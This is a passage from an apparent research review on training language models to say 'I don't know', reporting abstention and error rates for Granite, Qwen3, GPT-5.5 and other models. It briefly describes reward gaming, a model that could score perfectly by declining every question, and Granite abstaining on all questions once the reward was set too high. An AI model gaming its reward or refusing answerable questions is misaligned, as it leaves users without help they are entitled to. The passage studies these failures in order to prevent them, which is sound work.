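At r = −0.5, abstaining scores the same on average as guessing blindly among four options, and neither model learned to abstain. As r rose, both abstained more often, but Granite went from abstaining on 7% of the questions to all of them within a narrow range, so a developer who set r too high would get a model that answers no questions.

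Qwen3-4B adjusted more gradually. Before training, when it could choose "I don't know", it got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. At r = 0.3, both shares were about 17 percentage points lower. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the true share of wrong answers at r = 0.3 could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Jha and colleagues don't break the results down by difficulty, so the lost right answers might have been on easy questions or hard ones.

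The reward had no such effect on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite produced "I don't know" for only 0.03% of them, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen a reply that the model sometimes produces. The team therefore first trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, the model answered "I don't know" to 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers from 46% to 35%.

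Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward with no separate score for abstaining. Their system retrieves documents about the question and gives the model's response 1 point if nothing in it contradicts them, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it should earn as much as a correct answer, and a model trained on this reward alone could score perfectly by declining every question. A second training term prevents this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The team also stopped training if the model got more than 10% worse on any test of general ability.

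With this reward, Qwen3-8B gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. When the prompt required a best guess, its accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that the training changed which questions the model answered when answering was optional, without erasing its knowledge.

Models may need specific training to decline questions that have no answer. In AbstentionBench, even the most accurate model declined fewer than half of the questions it should have. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong with them. Its abstention, explanations and accuracy on answerable questions all improved during training, though accuracy improved least.

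### Which 2024 findings still hold

It is no longer generally true that models almost never decline to answer. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA Verified questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best AA-Omniscience score partly because it declines about a third of the questions. But some models still answer almost everything, including some of the most knowledgeable. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026 and left at most 6% of the questions unanswered, even though the prompt invited it to decline.

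Zhou and colleagues also found that wrong answers did not become rarer in larger models with further training. On AA-Omniscience, that trend has reversed between generations, at least in OpenAI's models. Wrong answers fell from about 49% for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.5 and at most 21% for GPT-6 Astra. These models differ in much more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

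Further training has continued to make models less cautious where developers rewarded preferred or correct answers and gave no credit for declining. Models became more cautious in the studies that did give credit for declining, which supports Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that developers' aims matter more than further training itself. Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

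How hard people find a question still predicts model errors to some extent, as the Dutch puzzles showed for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't test whether the newest models have a range of easy questions on which they hardly ever fail, or whether they decline more often as questions get harder. Gemini 4 Carbon's low share of wrong answers on expert-level questions, 5%, makes such a range more plausible than it was in 2024. But the 2024 study also found models that succeeded on hard problems and failed on simple ones of the same kind, so a good result on hard questions doesn't establish that the range exists.
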